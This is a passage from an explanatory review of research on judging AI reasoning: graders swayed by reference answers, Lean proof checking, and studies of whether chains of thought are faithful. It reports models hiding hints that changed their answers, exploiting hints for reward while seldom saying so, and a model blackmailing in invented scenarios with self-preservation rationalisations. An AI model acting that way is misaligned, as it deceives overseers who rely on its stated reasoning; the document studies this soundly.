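Even experts find it difficult to judge whether reasoning is sound. In a pilot for the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six people mark the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. Exploration was part of the difficulty, because a model can try an idea and drop it without making an error, but any false statement it makes along the way counts as one. Raw chains of thought contain far more exploration than these numbered solutions, so they are probably harder to mark.

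For the main study, the researchers labelled 237 solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. They combined human annotation with a debate between two models, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight other models then had to classify each solution as flawed or error-free and identify the first false step in the flawed ones. The main measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of flawed solutions a model flags and the share of error-free ones it passes, so guessing scores about 50%.

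Without the reference answer, the eight models averaged 63.7% balanced accuracy. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.5% and the much smaller Qwen3-32B 52.8%. On average, the eight models found the first false step in only 26.1% of the flawed solutions. When they had the reference answer, their average balanced accuracy rose to 79.6%, and they found the first false step in 37.9% of the flawed solutions.

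Most of the improvement in spotting errors came from comparing answers, which doesn't require reading the argument. Supplying the answer raised detection by about 30 points when the solution's answer was wrong. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, detection fell by about 8 points, although with so few cases this could be chance. A program that simply flagged every solution with a wrong answer would have scored 88.8% on this set.

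In a further experiment, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same but lied about the answer. When they told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct, the share of flawed solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the models saw the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had previously identified the exact first false step unaided, it passed the solution after being given this false assurance. When the researchers supplied a wrong answer alongside a correct solution, the share of solutions flagged rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step in the middle of a derivation that the researchers had labelled sound.

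Trusting a reference answer is partly reasonable, since reasoning that reaches a correct answer is less likely to contain an error. But it helps little in finding bad reasoning behind correct answers, and reference answers can be wrong. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions from the benchmark and judged the official answer defective in 16. They tested only models, so their results don't show how much a supplied answer or the length of a derivation would sway a human reader.

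Model graders also miss faults behind correct answers in other tests. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives examples of graders reading solutions with shuffled or missing steps. One grader solved the problem itself, confirmed the answer and ignored the scrambled order. Another noticed the reversed steps but still justified full marks. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert checked 15 steps that a model judge had flagged in solutions with correct answers and confirmed 7 as real errors. The judge and an automatic arithmetic check together found 36% of the flawed steps in those solutions.

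### What a Lean proof settles

In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, so no grader has to judge the steps. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which marks the gap and lets the rest of the file run. According to *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024), a proof can also be unfinished without containing "sorry".

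A complete Lean proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem. Lean would accept a proof that a straight fence with 25 gaps has 26 posts, but that proof wouldn't answer a question about the gardener's fence, which is a loop. MathArena uses a tool called Comparator to stop models from exploiting Lean's syntax to change a statement's meaning, and has a human expert check the translation from ordinary mathematics. The prose proof may need a separate check, because *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* notes that a model may describe one approach in words and use another in Lean.

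Formal proof is also much harder to produce. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 answered 74.1% of research-level questions that had a checkable final answer but proved only 17.1% of research-level statements in Lean. The two sets contain different problems, and a single formal proof can take thousands of lines if nobody has formalised the underlying theory.

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten longstanding mathematics problems. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten had Lean proofs with no "sorry", the placeholder Lean uses for a missing proof. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and that OpenAI warned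 that the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs and clarifying assumptions. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure covers only problems found within about a day and is weak evidence of how many remain. A company representative quoted by Retraction Watch said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to the same article. After the withdrawals, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

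For that 42%, a reader doesn't need to look for sign errors in the formal proof, but still has to check the statement and find out whether the result is new and matters. For the rest, the reader has to check the proof as the olympiad graders did, but with harder material and no marking scheme. Some of the papers are hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean version of such a paper could establish that its theorem is true and still leave mathematicians unable to explain why.

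## Do models say what actually influenced their answers?

A proof that Lean accepts is sound, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the result. The model might have remembered the answer, or found it in a note in the prompt, and written the proof afterwards. To find out, researchers can use a cue test, in which they add a hint to the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

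### The professor says Saturn

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether Mars, Jupiter, Saturn or Neptune has the shortest day, and the model correctly answers Jupiter. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Saturn, and the model answers Saturn. Unless the model's answer already varied between attempts, the hint changed it, and a faithful chain of thought would include the hint as a reason for the answer.

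| What the model writes before answering "Saturn" | Does it mention the hint? | Does it admit that the hint decided the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter and Saturn both turn in about ten hours. I can't separate them, so I'll trust the professor. | Yes | Yes |
| The professor says Saturn. It is less dense than Jupiter, so it must spin faster. | Yes | No |
| Saturn is less dense than Jupiter, so it must spin faster. | No | No |
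| Jupiter and Saturn both turn in about ten hours. I'll go with Saturn. | No | No |

A cue test checks whether a model acknowledges a hint in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a professor. The test counts a trace as unfaithful if it leaves out the professor, whether the model invents another justification, such as an argument about density, or gives no reason at all. If the model mentions the professor but then argues from density, the result depends on whether the scorer accepts any mention of him or requires the model to admit that he influenced its answer.

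Now suppose the researcher repeats this with 1,000 four-option questions, each time hinting at a wrong option that the model didn't choose at first. The model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions, and 80 of those traces mention the hint, so the raw rate is 40%. But models don't always give the same answer twice. On another 80 questions, the model switches to one of the two options that the hint didn't favour, or about 40 switches per option. If chance treats the options alike, about 40 of the 200 switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint, and a faithful trace has no reason to mention it in those cases. With m mentions, h switches to the hinted option and o switches to the other two, the corrected rate is:

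m / (h − o/2) = 80 / (200 − 40) = 50%

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a study by an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out a weakness in this kind of correction. A model that has ruled out two options switches at random only between the remaining two, so random switches aren't spread evenly across all the options. When METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice with no hint, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If 80 of the 200 switches in the example were random in this way, the corrected rate would be 67%, so the same 200 traces can yield a rate of 40%, 50% or 67%, depending on the correction.

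### Professors, graders and stolen answer keys

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They biased their prompts, for instance by arranging the answers in the worked examples in a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist concludes that this rules out the naive view that the question produces the chain of thought and the chain alone produces the answer.

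In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Further reinforcement learning on final answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When such training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

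Unfaithful traces in that study tended to be longer than faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space. But harder questions also produce longer traces, so question difficulty may explain part of the difference.

How often a model acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. METR describes an earlier Anthropic test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 60% of hints that imitated a user's or expert's opinion and none that imitated a way to cheat the grader. METR found that such figures were sensitive to how the prompt presented the hint.

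Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 MMLU and GPQA questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One of the six only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main analysis. The other five produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as dependent on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. These rates are not corrected for chance.

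DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition, and that DeepSeek's model may have changed since then. Any of these could change the rate without making the model more candid.

Young also scored the traces a second way, by first searching them for phrases such as "professor said" and then sending only the traces without a match to a panel of three other models.

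| What the hint claimed | Switches | Faithful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
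| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint. Many of the traces behind this gap probably name the professor and then argue for his answer on other grounds, like the trace about Saturn's density. The ranking of the models also changes with the method, although Young writes that it is stable across both. In his figures, Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 according to Sonnet and first according to the phrase search, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth.

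According to Sonnet, models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that relied on social pressure. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical violations. He also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that always reports using a stolen answer key may therefore still fail to mention that a user's opinion influenced its answer, and user opinions are a much more common influence in everyday use.

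Model size explained almost none of the difference in scores. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion parameters but scored 81.0% and 56.3%. Young attributes the difference to training methods, but the model families also differ in many other ways, and he didn't vary training while holding the rest constant.

Young also compared the models' chains of thought with their final answers. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, though people don't expect the answer to a multiple-choice question to include everything the model considered. Still, a customer who sees only the answer will usually not learn that the hint played a part.

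### Two questions that can't both be "no"

All these rates depend on hints that researchers planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 leading models without planting hints. They used 4,834 pairs of factual questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer to one question in each pair is yes and to the other is no. A model that repeatedly answers no to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be applying one consistent line of reasoning.

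In one pair of questions, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When they asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and wrongly answered no. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

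For the main count, each model answered every question ten times, and a pair of questions counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, for example ten right answers to one and five to the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of the same type, and its errors in the pair had to go in the direction of that lean.

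GPT-4o mini gave unfaithful answers to 13.5% of the pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku to 7.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning to 1.8%. Reasoning models did better, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 1,024 tokens. Claude's rate was that low partly because it sometimes declined to answer. On 27.1% of the questions, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear yes or no. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, but its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly, and it sometimes invented reasons for an answer it had previously declined to give.

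The 0.04% doesn't contradict Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poor result in the cue test, because Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a known hint had influenced the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including many in which the model may have known the facts and had nothing to leave out.

A less damning explanation is that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls. If it remembers the wrong release date in one version and reasons correctly from that date, its trace is mistaken but faithful. Consistent with this, 52% of unfaithful pairs in the median model involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues think the pattern of errors looks too selective for this explanation, but acknowledge that they haven't established the cause. The 18% of pairs in which the model used the same facts both times and changed only its argument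 are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness.

Ambiguous questions may also inflate these rates. Better filtering lowered the range from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, but the researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. That is more than the share of pairs they flagged for the best models, so those models' low rates may partly reflect flaws in the questions. Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for a rate of 13.5%.

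### Hints that take work to use

METR's main objection to the cue tests is that the hints were too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down, but it has to write out at least some of the work when a hint takes several dependent steps to decode. METR argues that planning sabotage or pretending to share a developer's aims is more like decoding a difficult hint than using an easy one.

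METR wrote 131 hints, some stating the answer outright and others hiding it in a puzzle. In one, an email gives the target as four more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. They also measured how often each model could decode a hint immediately, and classed the hint as needing written reasoning if the model's success rate was 1% or less.

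METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. Under the original instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed the models to use them. In 21,272 runs with hints that needed written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the hint. Even in those three, the model may have solved the problem without the hint.

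METR calls this standard "relaxed faithfulness". If a hint reads "7 + 8 × 2", a trace meets the standard by working through the multiplication and the addition, even if it attributes the numbers to a dream. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the hint, the models were not reliably faithful, even with difficult hints. The near-perfect result therefore shows that models write out the decoding, but not that they accurately report where the numbers came from.

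A reader may still be able to tell that something is wrong. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the hint. o3 correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. METR warns that the two groups of runs had different kinds of prompt. The runs with hints used problems the model being tested couldn't solve, while the others used problems it had solved at least once, which may have made detection easier.

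METR's results limit what the cue tests prove but don't overturn the tests' findings. METR expects simple influences, such as an applicant's sex affecting how a model judges a CV, to leave little trace in the chain of thought. Its prompt also told the models to use the hints, which may have made them mention the hints more often.

### An omission or a false account?

A model that writes "Jupiter and Saturn both turn in about ten hours. I'll go with Saturn" leaves out the professor's hint but says nothing false about the planets. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse this incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A Transformer computes many things in parallel, and a short text can't list everything that affected the result. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that, because reinforcement learning rewards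 accuracy, researchers should first ask why a chain of thought would mention anything at all.

To separate the two, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question from three small models. If n responses switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among k of them is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Zaman and Srivastava reasoned that this figure would rise with k if the traces were merely incomplete and stay flat if they were unfaithful. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B came close to 90% at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. The figure hardly rose for any model when the hint was an answer in the metadata or a row of black squares marking an option.

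The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because any mention rate above zero would produce one. If a model mentions the hint in only 13.4% of its responses, and each response is independent, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 90%. Someone who reads a single trace still has an 87% chance of seeing no mention. An omission misleads as much as a false statement when it concerns what the reader wants to know, though the distinction between the two is fair.

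### Predicting the next answer

Cue tests also only work on models that follow hints, and some newer models rarely do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the open models in *Lie to Me* still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of cases on average.

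Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive. If the explanation is faithful, a reader should be better able to predict what the model will say about a younger patient with the same symptoms. The researchers had other models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and calculated the share of the possible improvement that it delivered:

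NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, and five other models made the predictions.

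Explanations helped predict the answers of every model tested, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. This result came mainly from explanations written for users, but the researchers drew the same conclusion from reasoning traces. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. Qwen3-32B had an NSG of 35.6%, but a perfect predictor could have reached only 77.8%.

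To test whether explanations help simply because they describe the problem well, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. A model's own explanation therefore contains some information that another model's lacks, but the substitute explanations still provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

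In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. One such case was a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle even though no one had planted a hint.

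Mayne and colleagues stress that their measure is an average, which may not be enough when a single misleading explanation would do serious damage. The models also had no clear incentive to mislead, so a good score on heart disease predictions doesn't show that their explanations would be equally informative if they had one.

### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

Nobody has a definitive record of a model's reasoning to check these tests against, so *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) treats every existing metric as a proxy.

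*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares the metrics with a common set of labels for individual traces. It reports Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Five of the tests change the model's reasoning or the answer options and check whether the answer changes. On logic questions, their κ ranged from −0.15 to 0.30 across four models. The highest κ came from inserting mistakes into GPT-4o's reasoning. That test matched the labels 82.7% of the time, but a κ of 0.30 implies that about 75% agreement was expected by chance. The low scores are evidence against the tests only to the extent that the labels are right.

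*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests several new metrics on two models whose expected order comes from a separate criterion. All the metrics distinguished the models, but one put them in the wrong order. A metric can therefore show a statistically significant difference between two models and still rank them incorrectly.

Zaman and Srivastava found a similar conflict between established tests. Among the Llama 3.2 3B traces that were unfaithful by the cue test and could be examined with a second test, at least half contained a step that affected the answer. The published version of their paper reports such conflicts for reasoning models too. The tests partly measure different things, because a step can help produce an answer without revealing what prompted it.

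An influence on a model's answer can sometimes be detected without reading the chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a monitor identify the cases in which an authority's opinion had changed a model's answer. The monitor identified them correctly, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's success was therefore no evidence that the chain of thought was faithful, or even useful.

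These disagreements cast the most doubt on the exact percentages and the rankings based on them. Young's ranking of 12 models changes with the scoring method, and his 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 can't be compared directly with the 39% from Chen and colleagues. The finding that models sometimes leave out a hint that influenced them is less affected, because it depends on comparing answers with and without the hint over many questions and then reading the traces. Mayne and colleagues' results are also less affected, because they checked each prediction against the model's actual answer. To compare how faithful two models are, researchers need to give both the same hints, use the same scorer and correct for chance in the same way.

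## Does the written text carry out the computation, or only accompany it?

To test whether a model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer, researchers change the reasoning rather than the question, which is what cue tests change. Suppose a model adding 85 minutes to 9:40 in the train problem has written that 9:40 plus an hour is 10:40. A researcher changes this to 10:50 and lets the model continue. If it adds 25 minutes and answers 11:15, it was calculating from the written figure. If it still answers 11:05, it may have noticed the error, or it may have had the answer before it wrote anything.

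Researchers can look for an early answer with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something about a model from the numbers inside it. If a probe can predict the answer 11:05 before the model has written any arithmetic, the written arithmetic may not be how the model reached that answer.

### Cutting the chain short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model that predates reasoning models. The model wrote 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences, for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The researchers cut off each chain after each sentence in turn, made the model answer immediately, and counted how often this answer matched the one it gave after the full chain.

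The table shows two invented curves for four-sentence chains.

| Sentences kept | Same answer as the full chain, algebra problems | Same answer as the full chain, easy science questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 96% |
| 1 | 38% | 97% |
| 2 | 45% | 98% |
| 3 | 76% | 99% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Lanham and colleagues summarise each curve by the area over it (AOC), its average distance below 100%. A high AOC means the answer kept changing as the model wrote. Joining the algebra points with straight lines gives an average height of 56%, so the AOC is 0.44. The science curve averages 98%, for an AOC of 0.02.

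In a second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence of the chain, and the original model continued from there. In one example, the mistake changed the share of television owners who own at least four televisions from 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%.

| Question set | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | AOC, cutting | AOC, adding a mistake |
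|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems but to fewer than 10% of the school science questions. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

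Lanham and colleagues also had a model paraphrase the chains, and accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording was probably not carrying hidden information.

The later part of a chain of thought may serve a purpose even if cutting it leaves the answer unchanged. A model may reach 11:05 in its second sentence and spend the next ten checking it, and those ten would have mattered if the sum had been wrong. Lanham and colleagues add that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still explain it faithfully. For example, a model may remember a fact and then explain it correctly, without hiding anything.

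A recent version of the test gave similar results for models trained with RLVR. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cut chains at every tenth of their length and measured the probability of the model's original final answer. In nearly all the models, this probability rose as more of the chain was kept. This shows that the models don't generally settle on an answer early, though averaging over many questions can hide some where the answer never changed.

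### Sentences that change the outcome

Forcing an early answer can miss the most important sentence in a chain. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially works toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually leads it to 19. If the researchers force an answer right after that sentence, the model gets it wrong because it hasn't yet done the conversion.

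Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. They generate 100 continuations from just before a sentence S, where the model usually writes something else, and 100 from just after it. From the first set, they keep only those in which the replacement differs in meaning from S, as judged by a program that compares sentences. If p(a) is the share of these that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share when S stays in place, the sentence's "counterfactual importance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

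D<sub>KL</sub>(p ‖ q) = Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Suppose the model answers 19 in 40% of the continuations without the sentence and 90% of those with it, and answers 20 in the rest. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. A sentence that doesn't change the mix of answers has an importance of zero.

The researchers applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had more counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. A smaller model distilled from R1 showed the same pattern. Forcing the model to answer gave a different ranking, in which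 calculations affected the answer most.

The two rankings are compatible. If the researchers remove a calculation that the plan already requires, the model usually writes it again, so the final answer doesn't change. The calculation therefore scores low, even though the answer may depend on it. Plans and changes of approach score high because they determine which calculations follow.

Evidence from inside the model weakly supports the same conclusion. Some attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text, concentrated on a few past sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Sentences that got more attention from these heads tended to affect later sentences more, but the correlation was only 0.22. Disabling the 512 most concentrated of the model's 1,920 heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 others from the same layers reduced it to 37%.

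Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary. Their choice of problems also favours sentences that express plans or doubts, because the model solves these problems only about half the time, and the outcome depends on the route it takes. No single sentence could score highly on a problem the model always solves.

### Sentences the model would not have written

Lanham and colleagues' altered sentences came from another model. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that sentences the tested model didn't write can make a chain of thought look less influential than it is. A Transformer processes text the same way whoever wrote it, so the problem is the sentence itself rather than its origin. A handwritten line of doubt, for example, may fit the surrounding reasoning so badly that the model ignores it.

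Researchers tested whether sentences in a chain of thought affect what a model does, using invented scenarios in which it can blackmail someone or expose private information. In one set of trials, they inserted sentences they had written or taken from other chains, expressing things such as doubt or ethical concern. In another, they generated continuations from the model until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and kept that sentence. The inserted sentences had almost no effect on how often the model went through with the act. Some of the model's own sentences reduced the rate by up to 100%.

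The difference was much smaller in the lines right around the change. In the blackmail scenario, 62% to 65% of the foreign sentences shifted the model's immediate plan, compared with 67% of its own sentences. But after a foreign sentence, the model tended to return to its original plan before it acted.

Models also restore sentences that researchers delete. Macar and colleagues measured how many times they had to intervene before an idea stayed out of the rest of the chain. In chains that ended in blackmail, statements about self-preservation, such as one putting the model's survival above other ethical considerations, disappeared after about one to four interventions. Removing them completely barely changed the outcome (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail were more important.

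The researchers infer that self-preservation did not meaningfully drive the decision and that the statements about it were closer to rationalisations. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that writing those statements made little difference. The scenario was still in the prompt after the researchers removed the statements, and it could have influenced the model without being restated.

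### How early is the answer there?

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what a model's text reveals with what a probe can read inside the model. The study used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), gpt-oss-120b and smaller models distilled from R1. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU that mostly requires recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult 198-question subset of GPQA. Each question has four answer options.

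At each point in a chain, the researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways.

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Probe | The model's internal states up to that point |
| Forced answer | The model itself, made to choose an option at once |
| Text monitor | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading only the question and the chain so far |

The probe had to combine information from many tokens to predict the final answer. Its accuracy averaged 88% over all positions in R1's MMLU chains, while a simpler probe that looked at one token at a time averaged 32%, close to chance. A probe trained on random labels did no better than chance.

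On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 chains by R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% when the reasoning began and never fell below that. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident in option B from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning.

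The score is the difference between the rates at which the monitor's and the probe's accuracies rise. If the monitor's accuracy rises 60 points over a chain and the probe's rises 20, the score is about 0.40. A score near zero means the text and the internal states gain information at the same rate.

| Model and comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe against monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
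| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer against monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, probe against monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced answer against monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1. For gpt-oss-120b, the score on hard questions is still about half the score on easy ones, so the finding that hard questions bring out "genuine" reasoning rests mainly on R1. Even R1 had some leaning toward its eventual answer before it began reasoning about the hard questions. At that point, at least one of the probe and the forced answer matched its eventual choice on about 60% of them, compared with the 44% expected from two independent guesses.

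The size of the gap also depends on the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to make no prediction unless the text favored one option. The gap therefore shows that R1 did not state its answer early, but not that R1 wrote anything false or that its review of the options was useless.

Stopping a chain early tests more directly whether the rest of its text is useful. When the researchers ended R1's chains on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, with a threshold of 80%, it kept the same share of its accuracy and used half as many tokens. Much of the text on easy questions evidently made no difference to the answer, but the 3% loss in accuracy suggests that a little of it did.

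Backtracking, such as a single "wait", is modest evidence that a model is still undecided. R1's MMLU chains contained 2.0 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per 100 steps when the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 otherwise. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. According to the paper's abstract, these turning points occur "almost exclusively" where internal confidence shifted a lot, but in these counts they were only about twice as frequent when the probe was not confident throughout.

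Sometimes the text and the probe changed together. When asked about a line of Python 3, R1 initially leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it wrote that the versions differ and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction switched at the same time. But the researchers found no consistent order between changes in the text and changes in the probe. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times. This link did not hold on GPQA, and the results varied with the size of the jump and the number of steps the researchers considered.

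### An answer that is present but not in use

A probe can find information that a model isn't using. On questions the model usually gets right, a probe that detects which option best fits the question will predict the final answer as well as one that detects a decision. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to assuming that a model has committed to an answer because a probe can decode it early. In its experiments, the answer the model favoured changed considerably during the chain and usually settled on the correct one only near the end.

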